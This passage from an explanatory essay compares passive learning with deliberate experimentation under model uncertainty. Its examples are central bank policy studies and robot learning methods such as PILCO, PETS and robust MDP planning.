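Caution about the size of a move can also lead a bank to adjust gradually. If the remaining gap carries over to the next period and the bank applies the same rule again, it expects to have closed 80% of the original gap after one move, 96% after two and 99% after three. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* derives gradual adjustment as the best response more generally.

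### What a larger move teaches

If the strength of the policy changes at random every period, a bank facing the same target each time should move by 0.8 for ever. If b is fixed, a larger move also reveals more about it, as it did for the controller in the first section. With a shock variance of 0.25, Bayes' rule reduces the variance of b from 0.25 to

0.25 / (1 + u²)

That is 0.152 after a move of 0.8 and 0.125 after a move of 1. The larger move adds 0.05 to the loss in the current period. In the next period, the lowest expected loss is 0.132 after the smaller move and 0.111 after the larger one, a reduction of about 0.02. If the bank learned nothing more, the larger move would reduce the expected loss by that much in every later period, and after three of them the total reduction would exceed the initial 0.05.

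But the bank learns more about b from its ordinary moves, so the saving shrinks from 0.021 to 0.012, then to 0.008, and the bank needs five later periods to recover the 0.05. The table gives the expected loss over ten periods, excluding the part due to the shocks.

| How the bank acts | Expected loss over ten periods |
|---|---|
| Treats b as noise and moves by 0.8 every time | 2.000 |
| Follows Brainard's rule and updates its belief | 0.741 |
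| Opens with 0.9, then does the same | 0.723 |
| Opens with 1, then does the same | 0.732 |

These figures assume that the bank's estimate of b stays at 1 and only becomes more precise. In reality the estimate would also change, which makes the experiment less attractive. On average over the estimates that the first observation might produce, the larger move saves about 0.013 in the second period instead of 0.021.

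Learning is very valuable here, but planning to learn adds very little, because a bank that moves by 0.8 instead of 1 still learns most of what it could have learned. In the venture, by contrast, the planner learned nothing about its partner if it stayed out.

*The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty* (Prescott, 1972) studied this kind of problem with a single unknown slope and concluded that experimentation becomes important when uncertainty about the slope is large. According to a later summary by the economist Volker Wieland, Prescott's best policies differed noticeably from passive learning mainly when the estimated slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the example above, the estimate is two standard deviations from zero.

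A bank also learns little when inflation is already close to its target. If it wants inflation to fall by only 0.1 points, Brainard's rule gives a move of 0.08, which lowers the variance of b from 0.25 to 0.248. This may help to explain a result in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, in which Wieland weighed caution against experimentation in a larger model. The best policy was usually still less aggressive than one that ignored the uncertainty, except when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to its target.

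### Bold moves without any learning

Brainard's rule can also recommend boldness, even to a bank that treats b as noise. So far the shock has been unrelated to the strength of the policy. If their covariance is c, the best single move becomes

u = (b̄y* − c) / (b̄² + σ²)

Suppose the shock has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.8 with b, so that c is −0.4. The best move is then 1.12, larger than the certainty-equivalent bank would choose. When policy turns out to be strong, the shock tends to push inflation up, so the two partly cancel and a larger move reduces overall risk.

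The best policy also depends on what the bank is unsure about. Svensson and Williams (2008), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty*, used a standard model in which inflation depends on past inflation, expected inflation, and the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. When the effect of the output gap was uncertain, the best policy was more cautious than if the effect were known to equal its average, as Brainard's rule would suggest. When the bank was unsure how much inflation depended on its past, the best policy was more aggressive. Persistent inflation keeps adding to the loss, so it is probably worth bringing down early.

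### Passive learning against experiments

A direct test of deliberate experiments needs a planner that learns without them as a comparison. Svensson and Williams (2007), in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty*, set one up with numbers close to the example above. A gap X follows

X′ = X + Bi + shock

where i is the bank's move and B is either −1.5 or −0.5. The shock has a variance of 1, and each period B has a 2% chance of switching to its other value. If the two values are equally likely, the strength has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a bank that doesn't expect to learn closes a gap of 1 with a move of about 0.8.

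Svensson and Williams compared a bank that never updates its belief with one that learns passively and one that plans to learn. Across the situations they plotted, the bank that never updates had an expected total loss of between 10 and 25. Planning to learn lowered that loss by up to about 3, but the loss was at most 0.8 lower than with passive learning.

The bank that planned to learn experimented by moving more aggressively. If i is 0.8, the outcomes predicted under the two values of B differ by 0.8, which is less than one standard deviation of the shock. Raising i to 1.4 widens the gap to 1.4, so the bank can more easily tell from the outcome which value is right. The bank experimented this way mainly when it thought the policy was probably weak. Large moves carried no direct penalty in this example. Svensson and Williams report that adding one makes experiments worth even less, while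 ordinary learning remains valuable.

Experiments also lose value because B can switch. A bank that was certain of B today and then saw no more evidence would be only 83% sure of it after ten periods.

### Two theories of inflation

*Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation in the Days of Samuelson* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) applies the same comparison to a real dispute among economists. In the 1960s, many believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, a view associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. Robert Lucas later argued that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so planned inflation would not reduce it.

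Cogley and colleagues fitted a version of each theory to US data from 1948 to 1963, and the two fitted about equally well. Unemployment U is measured from its natural rate, π is inflation over a quarter, and v is the inflation that both the bank and the public had expected for that quarter:

- Samuelson and Solow: U = 0.0023 + 0.797 × (last quarter's U) − 0.276π + shock
- Lucas: U = 0.0007 + 0.847 × (last quarter's U) − 0.249(π − v) + shock

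The bank chooses v to keep both U² and v² small, but gives inflation a tenth of the weight of unemployment. Under the first theory it should use inflation to reduce unemployment, and under the second it should always set v to zero.

A bank that planned to learn reduced its total expected loss by well under 1% compared with a passive learner, and it identified the right theory only slightly sooner. The table shows the median number of quarters before the bank was at least 99% sure of the right theory, when unemployment started at its natural rate.

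| True theory | Initial probability of the true theory | With experiments | Passive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson and Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| Lucas | 1% | 97 | 107 |
| Samuelson and Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |

Luck made far more difference than experiments. In the second row, the middle 80% of runs took from 37 to 242 quarters with experiments and from 40 to 244 without them.

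Cogley and colleagues attribute the small gain to natural experiments. Inflation and unemployment fluctuate whatever the bank does, and the two theories predict slightly different results. A bank that believes the first theory also creates evidence unintentionally by raising and lowering inflation in response to unemployment. A bank that believes Lucas keeps planned inflation near zero and has to rely on the shocks, which is a milder version of the problem in the partner example. When unemployment is at its natural rate and inflation is zero, the two predictions for the next quarter differ by 0.16 percentage points, while the typical shock to unemployment is about 0.54 points. Because the difference is so small relative to the shocks, a bank wrongly convinced of Lucas's theory takes 267 quarters, or about 67 years, to change its mind.

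The best time to experiment was when unemployment was high. The first theory already gave the bank some reason to raise inflation then, and the bank also learned more by doing so.

The overall gain from experiments is small partly because the bank gives inflation little weight. When Lucas's theory was true, average inflation over ten years was 21% to 38% higher with passive learning than with experiments, because the passive bank took longer to give up its futile attempts to lower unemployment. Experiments became considerably more valuable when inflation and unemployment had equal weight, because the passive bank then varied inflation less and so learned less by accident. With a weight of 16 on inflation, the gain shrank again because neither bank was willing to create much inflation.

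These banks also had an unusually easy problem, because they knew every coefficient in both theories and one of the two theories was true. Cogley and colleagues concede that they may have greatly understated how hard it is for a bank with broader and vaguer doubts to learn. In *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation* (2008), they and Lars Hansen look for policies that would hold up if both theories, or the prior probabilities, were wrong. They find that guarding against wrong theories changes the policy differently from guarding against wrong prior probabilities.

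### A bank that gets stuck

Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* reaches the opposite conclusion about experiments, and the reason is easy to see from a small example in it. A planner chooses x and wants y to be zero. It knows that one of two relationships is true, and the shock has a variance of 1:

- y = 4 − x + shock
- y = −1 + x + shock

The right choice is 4 under the first relationship and 1 under the second. A passive learner that considers them equally likely chooses 2.5. Both relationships predict that y will average 1.5 at that choice, so the result cannot change the learner's belief. It keeps choosing 2.5 forever, missing its target by 1.5 on average.

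An experiment is worthwhile here. Choosing 4 once raises the expected loss by 2.25, but the two relationships then predict averages of 0 and 3, which are easy to tell apart. The planner can usually switch to the right choice straight away and reduce its loss by 2.25 in every later period.

Any two straight lines with different slopes cross at one point, and a planner who chooses the action at that point learns nothing about which line is correct. In Brainard's problem, the bank knows what will happen on average if it does nothing, so all the candidate lines cross at u = 0. A bank with a gap to close and a fair idea of the policy's strength will not choose u = 0. But when both the slope and the starting level are unknown, the lines can cross at the action that looks best.

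Wieland then allowed both numbers to take any value and simulated 1,000 runs. After 20 periods, passive learners were still more than 1 unit away from the right choice in 11% of runs, compared with 0.8% for far-sighted planners that experimented. Experimenting reduced the average total loss by 31%, from 63.2 to 43.7. Passive learners got stuck more often when large values of x carried a penalty. At the highest penalty tested, 33% were still more than 1 unit away after 40 periods.

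Some stuck learners eventually escaped after a run of unusual shocks. Their choices and results then shifted abruptly, although the relationship between the two had never changed. An economist who saw only the data could easily conclude that the economy had changed.

Wieland (1999), in *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, applied this to German reunification, when the central bank suddenly knew much less about how its policy worked. In simulations, a bank that set policy without considering what it would learn from the results could keep money growth and inflation too high for a long time, as happened after reunification. This was less likely when the bank took learning into account. Reunification also changed much else about the economy, so we can't tell from this one episode whether the German central bank was stuck in this way.

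### Objections to experimenting on an economy

Many economists dislike experimenting with a whole economy, even if calculations support it. Cogley and colleagues quote Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, who opposed policy experiments solely to improve estimates. Lucas thought that large social experiments "are best admired at a distance", because other people bear the consequences.

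The objection resembles the one to a self-driving car that brakes to test the driver behind it. It is persuasive when a bank gains as little from experimenting as it does in Svensson and Williams's examples. Svensson and Williams suggest that central banks may not need to face the ethical problem in such cases. But in Wieland's simulations, a bank that refuses to experiment also harms the public, because it misses its targets for years. A poorly designed experiment can still be worse than none, and Cogley and colleagues note that the best one is very hard to calculate once a bank has more than a few unknowns.

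### A public that learns too

In the examples so far, the economy responds mechanically to policy, but an economy consists largely of people who try to predict what the central bank will do. Kydland and Prescott argue in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that economic planning is therefore "not a game against nature". Even a policymaker who knows the size and timing of every effect can get a worse result by choosing the best action for each situation as it arises, because people anticipate those choices.

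An experiment can therefore change the quantity it measures. Under Lucas's theory, if a bank unexpectedly raises quarterly inflation by 2 percentage points, unemployment falls by about 0.5 points. A bank that took this as the fixed strength of its policy would try the policy again. But once the public expects the higher inflation, it no longer lowers unemployment.

Learning can make a central bank worse off when the public learns too. In their 2008 model, Svensson and Williams assumed that the bank and the public see the same data and update their beliefs together. When the effect of the output gap on inflation was uncertain, passive learning raised the total expected loss by 0.3 to 0.7, from a baseline of between about 20 and 28. They suggest that people's expectations reacted to each new piece of evidence, which made inflation harder to stabilise. Free information never hurts a planner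 deciding alone, but here it also changed what the public did.

Planning to learn still helped the bank in this model, but only by about 0.02. Unexpectedly, it helped by having the bank make smaller moves than the passive learner, so that the bank learned less from the results and its beliefs changed more slowly.

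## Robots that learn how their own bodies move

A robot that is learning to move has a simpler version of a central bank's problem, because it doesn't have to deal with a public that tries to predict its actions. It does not know how strongly its own motors act, but it can practise, and a failed attempt usually harms nobody else. Some of the many programs engineers have written for such robots deliberately treat this ignorance as random noise.

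### Learning to swing up a pole

Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced one of these programs, PILCO, in 2011. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe it in full. In their standard test, a pole hangs from a cart on a track, and the program has to push the cart back and forth until the pole swings up, then balance it there. The program starts without any equations of motion and proceeds as follows:

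1. The robot applies random pushes and records what happens.
2. The program fits a Gaussian process to the recordings. For each state and push, this gives an expected movement and a variance, which is small near the recorded data and large far from it.
3. The program predicts a bell curve for the next state, feeds that curve back into the model to predict the state after it, and continues to the end of the attempt.
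4. It adjusts the controller to lower the expected total cost of the predicted states.
5. The robot tries the new controller, adds the results to its data, and returns to step 2.

*PIPPS* (2019), which builds on this method, writes a sampled prediction as

y = f(x) + ε, where ε has variance σ_f²(x) + σ_n²

Here σ_f² is uncertainty about the model due to a lack of data, and σ_n² is the noise in the system. Once the program adds them, it can no longer separate them. PILCO also treats the model's error as independent from one step to the next, as if the weight of the pole changed at random every tenth of a second.

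With this method, a real cart learned the task from 17.5 seconds of practice, and a cheap, shaky robot arm learned to stack foam blocks with about 50 seconds of practice per block. Deisenroth and colleagues also ran the simulated cart with a certainty-equivalent version, which ignored its uncertainty about the model and used only the expected movement. That version never succeeded, while the full program, which treated ignorance as noise, succeeded 94.5% of the time. Random pushes rarely bring the pole near the top, so the program has to extrapolate, and a single best guess is then almost arbitrary.

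### Twenty-five steps of drift

Suppose a robot drifts sideways by the same unknown amount at every step, and its belief about that amount is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. After 25 steps it will be off course by 25 times the drift, so the standard deviation of its position is 25 centimetres. If a planner instead draws a new drift at every step, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is only √25 = 5 centimetres. The true chance of ending more than 10 centimetres to the left is 34%, but this planner calculates 2%.

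Treating model uncertainty as noise can also overstate the risk. Suppose the robot's wheels turn slightly too fast or too slowly by a fixed, unknown factor, which adds an error of about 1 centimetre to each step. If the robot drives 25 steps forward and 25 steps back, the errors cancel and it ends where it started. A planner that draws a new error independently at each step would predict a spread of about 7 centimetres in the final position.

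Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that treating model uncertainty as noise can understate it, but add that PILCO's bell-curve approximation is usually conservative, which works in the opposite direction. Lines (2019) roughly checked the net effect in *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*. Lines drew 100 complete models from PILCO's belief, kept each one fixed for a whole attempt, and simulated 100 attempts with each. If PILCO's forecasts had the right width, about 95% of these runs should have stayed within two standard deviations of its prediction. More than 80% did on the cart and pole, and about 70% did on a harder task with two linked pendulums. This suggests that the forecasts were too narrow, although Lines had to approximate PILCO's model to draw from it, which may account for some of the gap.

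The mistake is less serious when a controller keeps correcting the robot's course. If the drifting robot cancels half of its deviation at every step, the true spread settles at 2 centimetres, while the spread predicted with fresh draws is about 1.2. PILCO's controllers also respond to the current state, which probably helps explain why they work despite the error.

A robot that treated the drift as fixed could do better still by measuring it in the first step and subtracting it from every later one. PILCO does not plan for this, because in its forecasts the drift in one step does not help predict the drift in the next.

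### Curiosity without any value for learning

PILCO sometimes heads for unfamiliar states anyway, because of how it measures cost. The cost of a state at distance d from the target is

1 − exp(−d² / 2w²)

where w sets how close counts as close. The cost levels off at 1, so being very far away is hardly worse than being fairly far away. Suppose w is 1 and the program expects to end up 3 units from the target. If its forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected cost is 0.98. If the standard deviation is 3, the expected cost is only 0.80, because the robot might land near the target by luck. When the forecast is centred on the target, the preference reverses, and the expected costs are 0.11 and 0.68.

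PILCO therefore favours uncertain states while it is far from its goal and avoids them once it is close. If the cost were d², which never levels off, a wider forecast would always raise the expected cost, so PILCO would always avoid uncertain states. Such caution can be useful, as in experiments with obstacles, where PILCO kept the robot well away from them while its model was poor, and the robot never hit one, even during training.

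PILCO's objective does not reward learning itself. The expected cost depends on the total spread of the forecast, so a region with unpredictable gusts of wind scores as well as an unexplored region with the same spread, although repeated visits to the windy region would teach the robot very little. PILCO is a passive learner because it updates its model after every attempt but does not account for future updates when it plans. Lines found that when PILCO was learning efficiently, a large share of the uncertainty about its costs came from ignorance. On those tasks, PILCO largely favored uncertainty that it could reduce, but the method does not ensure this.

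### One model per step or one per trajectory

Gaussian processes work poorly with abrupt changes, such as a foot hitting the ground, and with large amounts of data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced them with five neural networks. Each network is trained on a different random resample of the robot's data and predicts a bell curve for the next state. The width of each curve represents randomness. Where data are scarce, the networks' predictions differ, and these differences represent ignorance.

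The program, PETS, tests many sequences of actions by simulating 20 trajectories for each. Like the self-driving cars, it replans after every action. Chua and colleagues offer two ways to simulate a trajectory. One picks a network at random for every step, which treats ignorance as noise. The other keeps the same network for the whole trajectory, which treats the robot's body as unknown but fixed. J. Andrew Bagnell and Jeff Schneider had already sampled whole models in this way for an autonomous helicopter in 2001.

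Suppose there are only two networks. One predicts a drift of 1 centimetre left at every step, and the other predicts 1 centimetre right. Both add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.

| After 25 steps | New network at every step | Same network throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from noise | 25 | 25 |
| Variance from disagreement | 25 | 625 |
| Standard deviation of position | 7.1 cm | 25.5 cm |

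Keeping the same network throughout a trajectory also lets the program separate the two kinds of uncertainty, by measuring how much trajectories from one network vary and how far apart the networks' averages are. If the network changes at every step, each trajectory mixes both kinds, and the program can't separate them this way.

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: the cart and pole, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running with a two-legged "half-cheetah". On the running task, PPO, a standard method that learns without a model, needed about 125 times as much data as PETS to reach similar performance. They also compared ways of carrying uncertainty forward, including both kinds of trajectory, the expected movement alone, and PILCO's bell curves, and found only minor differences. The type of model mattered more, and networks that represented both noise and ignorance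 did best on every task except the cart and pole.

The small difference is less surprising given how PETS plans. It replans at every step from the robot's actual position, so it can correct a bad long-range forecast before the error grows. It also scores each sequence of actions against all the simulated trajectories. Even when each trajectory keeps its own network, the plan can't include one action to take if the robot drifts left and another if it drifts right. The forecasts are then correct, but the plan's score still doesn't include any benefit from finding out which network is right. In contrast, the self-driving cars with contingency plans could prepare different actions for different drivers. Chua and colleagues noted that ignorance could guide exploration, but left this to later work.

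### Telling ignorance from noise

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, built the distinction into a single neural network. The network has an extra input z, which the program draws at random for every prediction. It stands for anything that varies and that nobody has recorded. The network's weights W stay the same from one prediction to the next, but the program is unsure of them and keeps a belief about their values. The variance of a prediction y then has two parts:

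Var(y) = Var_W(E[y | W]) + E_W(Var[y | W])

The first term is the ignorance that more data could reduce. The second is the noise that would remain if the weights were known.

Depeweg and colleagues used this to decide which data to collect next. They compared two programs, one that chose the points with the most ignorance and one that chose the points with the most total uncertainty. Here they measured uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. A third program used a Gaussian process, which assumes simple bell-shaped noise, and also chose by total uncertainty. The table shows how well each program predicted new data after 150 rounds, measured by log-likelihood (higher is better).

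| Task | Chooses by ignorance | Chooses by total uncertainty | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise varies from place to place | −1.79 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
| Outcomes fall into two clusters | −2.04 | −2.06 | −2.86 |
| Moving near an edge | 1.18 | 0.57 | −3.22 |

Separating ignorance from randomness made little difference in the second task because ignorance and total uncertainty were high in the same places. It helped most in the third task, where an agent that went over one edge of a square returned to the opposite side. Ignorance was highest near that edge, even though data were scarcest elsewhere, because movements near the edge were harder to learn and needed more data. A program that only visited the regions with the least data would have missed this.

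Whether a planner should seek or avoid ignorance depends on whether it can still learn. If a company has a fixed set of recordings from a machine and can't experiment, ignorance is only a source of risk. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) tested this case with 30,000 recorded steps from a simulated industrial system. A method that weighed randomness and ignorance separately balanced expected performance against the risk from model errors better than methods that ignored risk or penalised total uncertainty.

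The separation can fail without any obvious sign. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) trained the same kind of network with a common approximate method. The network reproduced its training data well but divided the uncertainty wrongly, compared with a slower, more exact calculation. Different combinations of random inputs and weights can fit the same recordings, so a network that fits well may still attribute the wrong part to noise.

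### Seeking ignorance and avoiding randomness

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, extended PETS with a planner that minimises

expected cost + w₁ × randomness − w₂ × ignorance

The designer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. A separate penalty applies when the predicted chance of breaking a safety rule is too high. The robot therefore explores places where its networks' predictions differ and avoids places where they all predict a wide spread of outcomes.

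In one simulation, an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges. The shortest was exposed to random gusts of wind, the longest had walls, and the third had neither walls nor wind. During training, PETS found a route over the third bridge and stopped exploring. With the bonus for ignorance, the agent explored much more of the map. It didn't keep returning to the windy bridge, because the bonus did not reward randomness.

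Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same well-trained model. PETS sometimes tried to cross the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. The planner with a penalty for randomness succeeded up to 96% of the time, though a very large penalty made the agent move slowly.

PETS minimises expected cost, but it estimates that cost from simulated trajectories. It took the windy bridge because a danger affects the estimate only if at least one trajectory goes wrong. With 20 trajectories, a 5% risk of falling will appear in none of them 36% of the time, and a search over many plans tends to pick plans whose samples happened to go well. The penalty helps because it uses the randomness each network predicts for the outcome, which can be high even if no sampled trajectory fails.

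The 96% is evidence for penalising randomness, but only weak evidence for separating it from ignorance. Little ignorance remained in the trained model, so a penalty on total uncertainty might have done equally well. The exploration results are better evidence for separation. Two of the four test environments aren't relevant to this question, because in them the researchers replaced the learned networks with accurate simulators and added noise.

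A bonus for ignorance also rewards learning that doesn't help with the task, as the information reward for a self-driving car does. Even so, Ma and Lee proved in 2025 that their planner, which gives ignorance more weight while there is still much to learn, performs well in the long run. Its total shortfall compared with the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of steps, which is close to the best rate any method can guarantee.

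The guarantee applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and only after a long time. With 100 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula reaches the best possible rate after roughly 400 million steps. The real cart learned to balance its pole in 17.5 seconds, so the guarantee is reassuring about the general approach but helps little in choosing a method for a particular robot.

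### When training ends

The programs described so far keep learning as they work. Many robots instead train in a limited number of places and then work in new ones. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. Standard training teaches it to rely on maps because it learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and looking through the windows would be better if it did so more than 5% of the time.

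The map of the new zoo shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read this one, so the location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. Each trial takes place in a single MDP drawn from the robot's belief about its surroundings, and the robot isn't told which one. They prove that a policy's average result in this POMDP equals its expected result in the real test, provided the robot's prior is right.

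In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong answer and kept guessing until it was right. Standard training produced an agent that kept repeating its first answer, even when it was wrong. An agent that moved on to its next most likely answer did much better on new pictures, although both had performed equally well in training.

Suppose the agent thinks a picture has a 60% chance of showing a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress. Trying these in order leads to 0.5 wrong answers on average. Repeating "shirt" would go on forever in the 40% of cases where the picture shows a coat or a dress. Planning with noise would still recommend repeating "shirt", just as it recommended pushing the locked door again in the first section. Adding uncertainty to a model isn't enough if the planner redraws that uncertainty at every step.

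Only one trial counts in this setting, so the agent should gather information only if it can use that information before the trial ends. Many learning programs instead explore for the benefit of later trials. Ghosh and colleagues built a program that approximates this single-trial behavior with several policies trained together. It did significantly better than standard methods on several tasks in Procgen, a set of video games that tests agents on levels they have not seen.

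### Planning for the worst model

A designer may care less about a robot's average performance than about what happens if its model is badly wrong. In a robust MDP, the planner has a set of plausible models and chooses the policy whose worst result across them is best. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the model, either once for the whole task or again at every step.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) calls these two versions static and resampled. The worst loss in the resampled version is at least as large as in the static one, because nature can still pick the same model every time. Suppose a robot has to walk along a ledge with a drop to the north, then along another with a drop to the south. The wind blows either north or south, and the robot loses 10 points each time it is blown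 towards a drop. In the static version, the wind keeps the same direction and blows towards the drop on only one ledge, so the worst loss is 10. In the resampled version, the wind can change between ledges and blow towards the drop on both, so the worst loss is 20.

In the drift example, the two versions agree. If the drift can be up to 1 centimetre in either direction, the worst fixed drift moves the robot 25 centimetres in 25 steps, and so does the worst series of drifts chosen separately at each step. Random errors partly cancel, but in the worst case the harmful errors add up. Letting the model change at every step can therefore make a worst-case planner too pessimistic but never too optimistic, whereas it made the planner that used probabilities too optimistic.

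Planning is also easier if the model can change at each step, because the planner can work backwards from the last step and find the worst model for each state separately. If the model is fixed, the choices of model at different states depend on each other, since the wind is the same on both ledges.

To avoid this difficulty, designers often assume that the model can vary independently from state to state. They call such a set of models rectangular. Under some further technical conditions, the same policy is then best in both versions, and it depends only on the robot's current state. In the example, a rectangular set allows a north wind on one ledge and a south wind on the other, so the planner gets the more pessimistic answer of 20 even if it treats the model as fixed.

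Because this policy does not depend on what the robot has seen, the robot gains nothing from learning. In the partner example from the first section, a worst-case planner would never join the venture, because joining could always mean losing 1.2. Worst-case planning can still include probing, as it does in Rantzer's controller, also from the first section. In that controller's problem, the same unknown parameters apply in every state, so the set of models isn't rectangular.

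### Attitudes to risk that allow step-by-step planning

Designers have proposed many compromises between the average and the worst case, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Benyamine and colleagues asked which of them allow a planner to work out its policy one step at a time, using only the visible state. They considered rules that depend only on how a policy's expected results are distributed across the possible models, and that never give a lower score to a policy for doing better. Their theorem leaves very few:

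| Rule for judging a policy | Model fixed | Model redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Best case | Yes | Yes |
| Average | No | Yes |
| Any compromise between these | No | No |

A small example shows why the average fails when the model is fixed. Suppose a robot earns 1 point at every step until it breaks down, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Its chance of surviving a step is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the chance is redrawn at every step, it averages one half, and the robot's expected total V satisfies

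V = 1 + ½ × ½ × V

which gives V = 1.33. If the chance is fixed, the true expected total is 2 ln 2, or 1.39. Putting 1.39 into the right-hand side gives 1.35, so the equation no longer holds. A robot that has survived for several steps is probably a sturdy one, but the equation assigns the same value to a working robot however long it has lasted.

It is still possible to plan for the average with a fixed model, because the theorem covers only planners that look at the visible state. Benyamine and colleagues note that adding more information to the state may restore step-by-step planning. Belief-space planning adds the belief, which would record how long the robot has survived. But finding the best policy for a fixed model drawn from several candidates is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works in every case. A planner that redraws the model at every step can find the best policy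 efficiently. This gives engineers a practical reason to treat ignorance as noise even when they know the robot's body stays the same.
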